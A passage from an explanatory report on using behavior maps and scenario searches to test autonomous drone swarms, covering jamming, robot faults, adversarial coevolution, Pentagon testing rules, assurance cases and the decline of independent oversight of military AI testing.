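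An engineer who tests 10,000 random missions under the first set of conditions will see about six accidents. She can update that figure when jamming becomes common only if she also recorded which missions were jammed. Even then, she has about five accidents in 100 jammed missions, which is consistent with a true accident rate under jamming of anywhere from roughly 1.6% to 11%.

A scenario map with jamming as an axis would help her by showing that accidents cluster in the jammed cells. It can't supply the two rates, because the search picks unusual runs. To measure them, she could run half of her 10,000 random missions with jamming. She would see about 250 accidents in that half, enough to estimate the accident rate under jamming to within 0.6 percentage points. She could then put any value of q into the formula. A map without the axis either contains no jammed runs or mixes them with the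 others, so it gives her no reason to split the tests.

The formula holds only if jamming becomes more frequent but otherwise stays the same. An enemy who jams sixty times as often probably also has better jammers. If the accident rate under jamming rose from 5% to 20%, the overall rate would be 12%, and she would need new tests to detect the rise under jamming.

The jump from 1% to 60% is invented, but war can change such proportions quickly. Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2024) reports figures from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Of 105 Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launched on 2 October 2024, 23 (22%) went astray, apparently because of Ukrainian jamming. On 1 and 2 December, 50 of 110 (45%) did. Those figures are too few to show a trend, but the institute found a significant increase over October and November as a whole.

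In late November, 38 stray drones also entered Belarusian airspace within two days. Belarus scrambled jets, and the institute inferred that Russia had not anticipated this effect of the jamming. These events are evidence that an accident rate measured in October can be badly out of date by December, though they are not evidence about emergent behavior, since Shaheds don't coordinate as a swarm.

### Robots that fail halfway

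Losses and faults change the swarm itself. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield tested their effect on ten real e-puck robots that had to move as a group toward an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly farther from their neighbors than robots in the shade, and this difference moved the group toward the beacon. The effect needed at least five robots, so a map made with ten would not show how four would behave.

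Bjerknes and Winfield then made one or two robots fail and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them. Some robots failed completely and became mere obstacles. In others, only the motors failed, which is the kind of fault that had held back swarms running the alpha algorithm.

| Failure | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline, if a failure caused no delay | 328 s |
| One robot, completely | 387 s |
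| Two robots, completely | 453 s |
| One robot, motors only | 879 s |
| Two robots, motors only | 1,279 s (in 4 of 10 runs, the swarm never reached the beacon) |

A scenario map with the number of completely failed robots as an axis would have made this swarm look robust. The engineer would have found the problem only if she had also included robots that had partly failed.

Bjerknes and Winfield argue that this swarm would cope worse as it grows, because a larger swarm moves more slowly and has farther to go before its last robot is clear. The time to get clear is proportional to the number of robots, at about 88 seconds for each, so a swarm of 40 would need about 59 minutes. If a robot lasts eight hours on average, between four and five of the 40 will fail in that time, but under the model's assumptions the swarm can tolerate only four failures. Its reliability is about 0.5, compared with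 more than 0.95 for a swarm of ten.

The model treats every failure as the worst kind and applies a limit of 10% failed robots, estimated from ten e-pucks, to swarms of any size, so its exact figures deserve little trust. The trend it predicts is more believable, and it means that a map of 20 patrol drones might not hold for 40 or for ten.

Other swarms barely react to a stationary robot. *Modelling and Control of Spatial Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes 100 simulated robots that arrange themselves in a regular lattice. When some of them froze after the lattice had formed, its quality did not change, probably because the lattice doesn't need to travel and so a frozen robot can't hold it back.

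The effect of faults also depends on the task. Bossens and Tarapore (2020), in *QED*, gave each of ten simulated robots either no fault or a random one, such as a wheel at half speed or false readings of its neighbors' positions. Robots that had to gather in one place lost at most 20% of their performance, while robots that had to flock lost between 60% and 100%. An engineer who had shown that a swarm tolerates these faults while gathering would still know very little about how the same robots would perform on a mission that requires them to move together.

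Communication loss needs the same kind of test. *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024) compares 50 simulated trials in which the whole swarm loses communication for 30 seconds with 50 in which it doesn't. The patrol engineer could make the length of the outage an axis of her scenario map, since drones that can manage 30 seconds without contact may drift apart after five minutes.

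Wartime figures are hard to use for testing whether a map still holds. According to Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*, Ukraine's interception rate for Russian jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74% during an October 2026 disruption of Starshield, an American satellite service that many Ukrainian interceptor drones depend on. But the rate also includes kills by fighter jets, so the interceptor drones' own rate could have fallen much more.

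### An enemy is not like the weather

The wind doesn't come from a particular direction because the drones are weak there, but an enemy might. Let a stand for what the enemy controls, such as jamming and the path of an intruder, and w for what nobody controls, such as the wind. If h(a, w) is the chance of an accident, an enemy who has found the best attack can raise the accident rate to

max over a of Σ P(w) · h(a, w),

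where the sum runs over all kinds of weather. The engineer can still average over the wind, but for everything the enemy controls, she has to use the worst value.

Suppose the patrol drones collide only if an intruder approaches from one particular degree of the compass and starts jamming within one particular ten-second window of a ten-minute mission. An enemy who picks the direction and time at random would cause a collision about once in 21,600 missions, but one who knows them could cause it every time.

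To learn them, the enemy needs a captured drone, a good simulator or a long series of observed missions. A stolen scenario map would save most of that work, so a developer who makes one has to guard it.

An enemy can also move outside the tested conditions. Outlook India's *Russia's Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine's Air-Defence Gap*, which draws on Reuters, reports that Ukraine learned to destroy around 90% of propeller-driven Shaheds, which fly at less than 200 km/h. Russia responded with jet-powered drones that fly at 240 to 500 km/h, launching about 450 in June 2026 and 2,850 in August. When Ukraine tested new interceptors in early July, several became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 km/h, and others crashed. A scenario map that covered target speeds only up to 200 km/h would not have included the jet-powered drones, even if every cell were full.

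Ukraine then adapted. According to UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*, its air force says it shot down about 40% of these drones in July, about 60% in August and up to 85% on some later days. In *More than 50% of enemy aerial targets are jammed by EW systems*, the head of electronic warfare in Ukraine's ground forces describes a similar cycle in which his side finds a new way to jam, Russian strikes fail, and Russia improves its drones. These are one side's claims about its own success, but it would be strange to assume a constant accident rate in such a war.

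### Evolving both sides

A search that holds the swarm fixed and varies the attack, as MADRID did with the football program TiZero, can find weaknesses in today's swarm. It can't show what the enemy will do after the developer has fixed them. Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, let both sides change. They work at the IT University of Copenhagen and at armasuisse, the Swiss defense procurement agency. Their algorithm, GAME, proceeds as follows:

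1. Draw a set of random strategies for the Blue side and hold them fixed.
2. Run a version of MAP-Elites for the Red side, with a separate map for each Blue strategy, so that Red strategies compete only if they faced the same opponent.
3. Pool the stored Red strategies, group them by similarity of behavior, and pick the best one in each group.
4. Hold these fixed and evolve Blue strategies against them.
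5. Keep alternating.

The main test was a battle game with 160 units on each side, including archers, cavalry and healers. All units on a side follow the same rules and see only 15 m of a battlefield 100 m wide. This makes them fairly similar to a swarm, although a side can also mark a shared target position. The score was the damage done to the other side. Anne and colleagues used an image-recognition network to turn video frames of each battle into 2,560 numbers, which replaced hand-chosen descriptors. One run had 20 generations of 100,000 battles each.

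An arms race developed in one of three runs. The share of stored Red strategies that attack the weakest enemy archers rose from zero to 40%, and the share of Blue strategies that heal their own archers rose from 1% to 30%. A search against a fixed Blue side might have found the attack on the archers, but not Blue's healing in response. The other two runs did not produce an arms race, so a developer who runs the algorithm once sees only one way the conflict could develop and can't treat it as a forecast.

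GAME has several limits as a safety tool. Every battle used the same random numbers. When Anne and colleagues replayed battles with different ones, the strategies kept nearly the same ranking, but individual scores changed by an average of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In two other games, a wrestling match between soft robots and a card game, GAME found stronger solutions than a one-sided search but filled fewer cells of the map. Stronger solutions suit someone who wants to win, but a safety engineer might prefer the fuller map, because even a weak opponent that behaves oddly could make drones collide. The score also rewards only victory, so an engineer looking for accidents would have to change it.

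*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a partly different team, raises a more basic difficulty. In a contest, a strategy has no behavior of its own, because its score and its measurements both depend on the opponent. The team played strategies against one another in three small games, one of which has a fast cat chasing a slower but more agile mouse for up to five seconds. The best mouse escaped from about 87% of the cats, but every mouse, including that one, met some cat that caught it within about 1.8 seconds, a weakness that an average over all the cats would hide.

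Having many strategies to choose from gave limited protection. With GAME's original way of choosing opponents, a single mouse could typically beat every cat in a set. A better method, which chooses opponents that rank the other side's strategies differently, raised the number of mice needed to two. The same problem could affect a drone swarm that carries its whole map on board and switches among the stored controllers, as has been proposed. If all the controllers share a weakness, an enemy needs to find only one attack.

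### Wider maps and newer maps

One way to account for changing conditions is to make them axes of the map. Bossens and Tarapore did this with a map of 4,096 cells, one for each combination of six environmental conditions with four values each. For example, the number of robots ranged from 5 to 20, and the distance at which they could locate one another ranged from 25 cm to 2 m. Each cell stored the best controller found for that environment.

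The map helped even with faults that the search had never included. Faults cut the median performance by 23%, but switching to the best stored controller reduced the loss to 8%. Maps with ordinary behavior descriptors did nearly as well, with losses of up to 12%. Flocking was the exception, since no map contained a controller that made faulty robots flock properly. The wider map's best controllers for spreading out also did worse in normal conditions than those from maps made in a single environment. Bossens and Tarapore assumed that the swarm could find the best stored controller without any time or effort, which a damaged swarm in flight could not do.

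Such a map pairs each environment with a different controller, so it doesn't show how any one controller behaves in all of them, which limits its value as evidence of safety. Its high coverage, an average of 4,094 of the 4,096 cells, isn't impressive because the software sets the environment directly and can therefore fill any cell.

A scenario map over many conditions would close the gap, except for conditions that nobody foresaw. The computing time depends on how finely the engineer divides each condition. Eight conditions with four values each make 65,536 cells. At the speed of the Norwegian drone simulations, 25 runs per cell would take five and a half days. With ten values per condition, the same number of runs per cell would take about 23 years.

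The engineer can also remake the map after each change. This works well for software updates, because she knows exactly what changed and can start by replaying every scenario that caused an accident before. A search as long as the one for the Norwegian drones would fit into most update cycles. A new enemy jammer is harder to handle, because somebody first has to find out what it does to the radios and build it into the simulator, and the swarm may be flying in the meantime. Official retesting rules also have to settle which changes are large enough to require a new map.

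Restricting the swarm to mapped conditions is simpler still. A commander can check the wind, the software version and the number of working drones before launch, but she can't know whether the enemy will start jamming ten minutes later. If she refuses to launch whenever there is jamming, the enemy can ground her swarm by switching on a transmitter.

### Noticing that the swarm has left the map

The remaining option is for the swarm to detect during the mission that conditions have moved outside the range the map covers, and then to land, return or switch controllers. Bossens and Tarapore suggest that the swarm identify its environment and switch to the matching controller from the map. Monitors that override the controller could enforce the decision.

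Suppose a detector recognizes 95% of jammed missions in time to land the drones safely, and raises a false alarm in 2% of the others. If 60% of missions are jammed, it cuts the accident rate from 3% to about 0.15%. If only 1% are jammed, it still prevents most accidents, but two out of three alarms are false. Operators might well switch it off during a quiet period and forget to switch it back on when the jamming starts.

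Checking each reading separately can miss untested combinations. The map may include winds of up to 8 m/s and swarms of 15 to 20 drones, but no run with 15 drones in an 8 m/s wind. The engineer could use the novelty search formula to measure how far current conditions are from the k most similar scenarios on the map. A high value would mean that the swarm is in conditions unlike those tested. This works only for conditions that the drones can measure. Under the GPS attacks that Yao and colleagues studied, every reading could look normal.

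Gradual change is also difficult to handle, because a worn motor has no obvious point of failure. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes that swarms predict such faults and deal with them before they hinder the mission. In almost all the cases tested, this worked at least as well as reacting after a fault occurred. A robot with a partial fault may not notice it, so its neighbors may have to. *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) develops a way to detect failed robots from outside, using internal models.

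Detecting a change helps only if the swarm can then do something safe. Twenty drones that all turn for home at once may collide on the way, and if their radios are jammed, they can't agree on who goes first. The engineer therefore also has to map how the swarm behaves during the retreat, without radio contact and with some drones already lost.

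## Where maps could enter the testing of autonomous weapons

A developer can map how a swarm patrols, reacts to attack and retreats, but officials must accept the evidence for an armed swarm before it can be fielded. Most of the rules they follow specify what a developer must show, but not how. Behavior maps could therefore be used at several points in the process, though no known rule guarantees that they will be.

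### What the rules ask for

In the United States, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Developers must test such weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must give commanders good reason to expect that attacks will stay within the intended area and time. They must also analyze unanticipated emergent behavior. Although this requirement applies to single weapons as well as swarms, it is probably a developer's best argument for submitting a map.

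Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to help with these reviews, but no major new limits on development.

Another revision of the directive is overdue. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The update was due in early September, but none is known to have appeared by early December. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which may stay classified. If those methods include automated searches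 for failures, they could do more than the directive does to bring behavior maps into testing.

The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and its definition of robustness includes keeping up performance outside the intended operating conditions. Random missions drawn in realistic proportions are the natural evidence for reliability, while a scenario map that extends beyond the intended conditions is better suited to robustness. If the patrol drones are cleared for winds of up to 8 m/s, a collision at 9 m/s shows that they aren't robust just beyond that limit.

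It can also be unclear whether the rules treat a swarm as an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for them one by one.

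An engineer could simulate this with a scenario map, with the tanks' scatter on one axis and the drones' distance from the original formation on another. The map might show that the swarm stays within 500 m as long as the tanks do, but spreads out over several kilometers once two of them drive off in opposite directions. A commander would want to know that before launch, but she couldn't use the map to settle the legal question of whether a tank 3 km away still belongs to the group she selected.

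The Pentagon issued manuals in December 2024 on the operational testing of autonomous systems and on validating the simulations used in such tests. Testers verify a simulator by checking that its software does what the designers intended, and validate it by comparing its results with reality. An official then accredits it, which means accepting it for one stated use. If the patrol simulator is accredited for estimating how much ground the cameras pass over, that accreditation does not extend to evidence about collisions.

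Lawyers also review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that are party to it to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. The United Kingdom is a party, and its Ministry of Defence has also published JSP 936, a 2024 directive on making military AI dependable throughout its life. British defense projects already produce safety cases, and a map would fit naturally in those as evidence.

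None of these rules is known to require a behavior map, and outsiders can't easily find out whether a developer has ever submitted one. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) said the department couldn't comment on how it reviews any particular weapon under the directive.

A new treaty on autonomous weapons could change what states have to show. The United Nations had hoped to conclude one by 2026, but in July of that year Just Security wrote that the core goals were still unmet, largely because countries disagree about how to define these weapons.

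### An opening in the Pentagon's guidebook

The most promising place for a map is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which offers non-binding advice, mainly to the independent government teams that test a weapon during its development. Its methods include assurance cases, adversarial testing, and extensive use of simulation.

One reason for using simulation is the number of conditions. Trying ten values for each of 12 conditions gives a trillion combinations. Running each one once would take about 9,000 years at the speed of the Norwegian drone simulations. The guidebook treats the adequacy and coverage of tests as a separate challenge. It uses "coverage" to mean how much of the range of conditions the tests include. A developer who instead reports the share of a map's cells that are filled could cause serious confusion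 if the reviewer expects the guidebook's measure.

The guidebook's section on automated outlier search and boundary testing describes a method with a purpose similar to that of behavior maps, though it doesn't mention them. Testers run a model of the system many times and look for results that are unusual or that change quickly from one set of conditions to the next. The Department of Defense recommends this method for large test spaces and for choosing where to test in the real world.

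Outlier detection can use a standard statistic, the z-score:

z = (value − mean) / standard deviation.

Suppose the smallest gap between two patrol drones averages 5 m across all runs, with a standard deviation of 1 m. A run with a smallest gap of 1.5 m has a z-score of −3.5, so software that flags z-scores above 3 or below −3 would flag that run.

Flagging outliers by z-score works for rare dangers but not for common ones. If the drones collide in a third of all runs (a gap of 0 m) and keep a gap of 5 m in the rest, the mean gap is 3.3 m and the standard deviation is about 2.4 m. A collision then has a z-score of −1.4, which is not extreme enough for the software to flag. A detector for collisions, or a map that keeps the worst run in each cell, would reveal the problem.

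Boundary testing is a search for the point where the outcome changes. Suppose the patrol swarm stays together when an intruder stands still and splits when one crosses the circle at 16 m/s. The engineer simulates 8 m/s and the swarm stays together, so the boundary must lie between 8 and 16. She then tries 12 and keeps halving the interval. Six simulations narrow it to 0.25 m/s, whereas trying every step of that size would take 63.

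The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which the guidebook recommends for this purpose, does something similar with many conditions at once. Developed at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the tool runs a vehicle's software through complete simulated missions and scores each one. A statistical model uses those scores to predict where a small change in the scenario would change the outcome most, and the tool runs more missions there. It then groups the results by type of outcome, which gives testers examples from both sides of each boundary between types.

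The tool resembles a search for a scenario map, but boundary testing concentrates on places where the outcome changes, while MAP-Elites tries to fill every cell of the map.

That difference matters if a danger lies in the middle of a region that looks safe. Suppose the swarm also splits when the intruder flies at 4.1 to 4.3 m/s, because the intruder keeps pace with the drones and they mistake it for a neighbor. The engineer who halved the interval missed this because she never tested speeds below 8 m/s. The planning tool samples more widely before it narrows its search, but it could still miss such a narrow band. A map with the intruder's speed as an axis would force the search to try slow intruders too. The map would be less efficient for studying a boundary the engineer already knows about, because most of its runs would be far from that boundary.

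In a guidebook, the Department of Defense says outlier and boundary searches let testers efficiently characterize the regions in which a system operates safely and effectively. This is too optimistic for a swarm, because a search can locate only the edges of dangers it has found. The Department does state that the method needs sufficiently representative simulations, but that is a demanding requirement for robots that jam against walls or one another.

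A separate section of the guidebook recommends automatic domain randomization, in which software randomly varies conditions such as weather, terrain and sensor noise within limits that testers choose. If the testers draw those conditions in realistic proportions, a developer following the guidebook could produce both sets of runs that a safety engineer wants, one from a search for problems and one from random missions.

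### From hazard analysis to software updates

Different types of map are useful at different stages of testing. Before developers settle on a program, they can use a controller map to find out what the hardware can do. Analysts also list hazards at this stage, and the Department of Defense suggests they use System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They chart what controls what, then ask how each command could cause harm, for instance by coming too late. The method can find dangers that arise from interactions even when no part has failed, but the results depend heavily on the analysts' expertise.

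A controller map could give those analysts concrete behaviors to examine. Suppose it contains a ring of 20 armed drones, all facing a target in the middle. Each drone has another directly opposite, in its line of fire. If the ring is 80 m across, neighboring drones are about 12.5 m apart, so a rule against firing when another drone is within 10 m would not prevent the crossfire. An analyst who sees the ring can add that hazard to the list while the design is still easy to change. The engineer doesn't need to show that the final controller will produce the ring, because the map is being used to decide what later tests should check.

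Once there is a controller to test, the engineer can use a scenario map to choose some of the live flights. A pair of scenarios on either side of a boundary may be the most informative choice, rather than the worst scenario on the map. For example, if the simulated swarm stays together with an intruder at 11 m/s but splits at 12 m/s, she can fly both scenarios. If the real swarm splits in neither flight, the simulator may have put the boundary in the wrong place, and she can repeat the flights to rule out chance. Two flights at 16 m/s could both end in a split without revealing this error. She still needs some random flights to look for dangers the simulator leaves out.

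The map can also help set operating limits. Suppose an engineer searches for scenarios in which a patrol drone leaves the 100 m circle, using wind speed and the number of failed radios as the map's axes. The invented results below show the lowest wind speed at which the search found a drone outside the circle.

| Failed radios | Weakest wind with a drone outside the circle |
|---|---|
| 0 | None found up to 12 m/s |
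| 1 | 11.1 m/s |
| 2 | 9.6 m/s |
| 3 | 8.2 m/s |
| 4 | 6.3 m/s |

A wind limit of 8 m/s with up to three failed radios looks acceptable, but the margin is only 0.2 m/s. If the wind gauge can read 1 m/s too low, the drones might take off in a 9 m/s wind while the operator believes she is within the limit. The engineer could restrict the 8 m/s limit to flights with no more than two failed radios, but a third might fail after takeoff. A limit of 6 m/s for every flight is simpler and leaves a margin of 2.2 m/s with three failed radios.

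Further searching can only lower the figures in the table. The engineer may find a drone outside the circle in a weaker wind, but the runs in which she has already found one still count. She should therefore treat the figures as upper bounds on where the danger begins, and keep more margin if she has searched only briefly.

When she replays the old map's scenarios after a software update, she should also replay them with the old controller and new random numbers, to see how much of any difference is chance. Suppose the map holds 340 scenarios and she repeats each one 20 times, which takes about half an hour at the Norwegian speed. If the old controller produces 31 collisions in those 6,800 runs, 29 with the new one would mean the update has made no obvious difference, while 90 would mean something has changed.

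Replays test only the scenarios that the search found with the old controller. An update that prevents every known collision may cause a new kind outside the stored scenarios. A replay without failures is a reason to continue with the update, but the tester still has to run a new search before claiming that the new controller has passed the same test as the old one.

This could become important if the Pentagon restricts repeat reviews. *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, from ExecutiveGov, describes a September 28, 2026, order on counter-drone weapons that bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later reissued his guidance in a corrected version.

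Limiting new tests to material changes can save unnecessary work on a single weapon. For a swarm, somebody has to decide whether a small change in the controller is material, and the size of the change is a poor guide. Lowering the patrol drones' separation force from 0.80 to 0.74 looks trivial but could make them collide. The reasoning also risks being circular, because a new danger is supposed to justify the tests, but nobody may discover it without them. Half an hour of replays could give a reviewer grounds to ask for more tests.

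### A piece of an assurance case

Suppose the developers of an armed patrol swarm want to claim that a drone leaves the circle on fewer than one mission in 1,000. The claim applies to one software version, with 20 drones at takeoff, winds of up to 6 m/s and no more than three radio failures. This claim needs at least the following support.

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | What the scenario map contributes |
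|---|---|---|
| Engineers looked for ways a drone can leave the circle and dealt with those they found | Search log, fixes, new searches after the fixes | Most of the evidence |
| Simulated drones leave on fewer than one mission in 1,000 | 10,000 random missions in which none left | Nothing, because its runs are not typical missions |
| Real drones behave enough like the simulated ones | Flights and tests of the physics | A choice of flights, but no evidence by itself |
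| Operators will stay within the stated conditions | Checks before launch, monitoring in flight | Suggestions for the limits |

The map is strong evidence for only the first of these supporting claims, which is about what the engineers did and found. It doesn't show how many ways of leaving the circle the engineers missed. The case also doesn't cover whether the drones recognize their targets correctly or whether an attack would be lawful. Those questions need separate arguments.

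The hardest part is connecting the simulation to reality. Ten thousand random simulated missions in which no drone leaves the circle put the simulated exit rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, well within the claimed 0.1%. But if the engineers make 30 random real flights without an exit, the real rate could still be as high as 9.5%. To support the 0.1% claim from flights alone, they would need about 3,000 flights without an exit, or 500 hours of flying at ten minutes each.

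They could do that, claim less, or fit each drone with a separate cutoff that disarms it outside the circle. With the cutoff, the claim would change to say that a drone is outside *and armed* on fewer than one mission in 1,000. If the cutoff works in all 299 ground trials, they can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most 1% of the time. Multiplying the two limits gives 9.5% × 1% = 0.095%, just under the 0.1% limit in the claim. Since either limit could be wrong, the combined confidence is only about 90%.

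That calculation assumes that a drone's departure and the cutoff's failure are independent. If false GPS signals draw a drone out of the circle and the cutoff also relies on GPS, the two will happen together, and multiplying their probabilities will give the wrong answer. The engineer can use the scenario map to check for this, which is a better use of it than adding up its safe cells. If every exit on the map involves a false position, the cutoff needs another way to locate the drone.

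A reviewer can judge the map only if certain records come with it:

- the versions and settings of the simulator and the controller, since either may have changed after the search
- the descriptors, the score and the boundaries of the cells, which determine what the map can distinguish
- the number of runs, the random seeds and the rule for stopping the search
- every run, or enough information to replay it, including those the search discarded
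- every comparison with real drones, including flights that contradicted the simulator

Suppose the reviewer receives a grid of 340 cells, none of which shows a drone outside the circle. Without the search records, she can't tell whether the search made 10,000 attempts or 400, or whether it discarded runs with stray drones because they scored badly. She also can't tell whether the engineers reran a failed search with easier settings until they got a clean result. Such reruns would be harder to hide if the engineers had to keep a signed record of every search, started before the first one.

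Software developers already face a similar demand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that new Pentagon rules took effect on September 8, 2026. Teams that use AI to generate or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, and include that record in a package of evidence. Those rules may not apply to a search such as MAP-Elites, but the same package could hold a map's records.

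Flight records should also show why a drone left the circle. The Department of Defense recommends equipping autonomous systems with tools that record what the systems sense and how they reach decisions. If a simulated drone leaves because of a gust and the real one leaves because of a faulty compass, the matching exits appear to confirm the map. The recordings would show that the simulator predicted the exit for the wrong reason, so the reviewer should not count the flight in the simulator's favor.

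### Faster fielding and fewer testers

All this assumes that someone has the time and independence to check the records. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026) argue that the military can now field software faster than it can objectively assess it. Both have run the Pentagon's operational test office, which Congress created to judge independently whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions. They want more simulation and automated testing, along with independent oversight, but they say simulation can't yet fully replace real-world trials.

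Under Replicator, a Pentagon drone program, some prototype contracts took as little as 110 days from concept to award, compared with 12 to 18 months under older procedures. At 16 hours per map, a computer cluster like the one the Norwegian team used could produce 165 maps in 110 days. Computing is therefore unlikely to slow a fast program. Flying the suspicious scenarios and having people study the results will take much longer, and managers in a hurry will be tempted to shorten that work.

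The operational test office has lost much of its capacity to object. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. It can still ask for the log behind a map, but has fewer people to review it.

Meanwhile, the pressure to field swarms has increased. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes Swarm Forge, a project in which combat units and technology companies find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with AI. In September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unify the military's scattered drone efforts. A memo of November 30 sets a deadline of October 1, 2027, for the command's first working capability, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

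It matters who will test the drones that this command promotes. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists organizations to watch, including the Pentagon's unmanned systems office for developing technology and testing it during development, and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would also give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Such arrangements could shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, which suits how engineers use maps. But the people deciding whether a swarm is ready would also have a deadline for deploying it.

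As independent testing weakens, clean maps lose more of their value than maps that show a hazard. Anyone with the simulator can replay a collision found in a map, and if it happens again in flight, even a reviewer who wants the program to succeed will find it hard to dismiss. The value of a clean map depends on how hard the developers searched and how honestly they reported the results.

According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials from ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. A map needs to be compared with what happens in use, which would be impossible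 without monitoring. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff the guidelines for responsible AI had filled three of its ten positions as of February.

Hegseth's counter-drone order adds pressure to move quickly. ExecutiveGov reports that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and that officials will grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Delay can get people killed when enemy drones are attacking a base. But if officials treated a clean map as a test indicating low risk, a swarm could enter service based on simulations alone.

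The same order calls for legal reviews within ten days of the lawyers receiving the information they need. Watching all 340 stored runs of a patrol map at normal speed would take about 57 hours, more than a typical working week, so a lawyer reviewing a swarm under such a deadline would probably see a summary. The obvious summary is a picture of the map with safe cells in green and dangerous ones in red. An all-green picture looks like a finding that the swarm is safe, even though each cell may represent only one run.

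Developers could make the map harder to misread by coloring a cell green only if someone has flown its scenario with real drones and seen no hazard. If they have flown 47 of the 340 scenarios, at most 47 cells could be green. The other 293 would stay gray, even where the simulated drones behaved perfectly.
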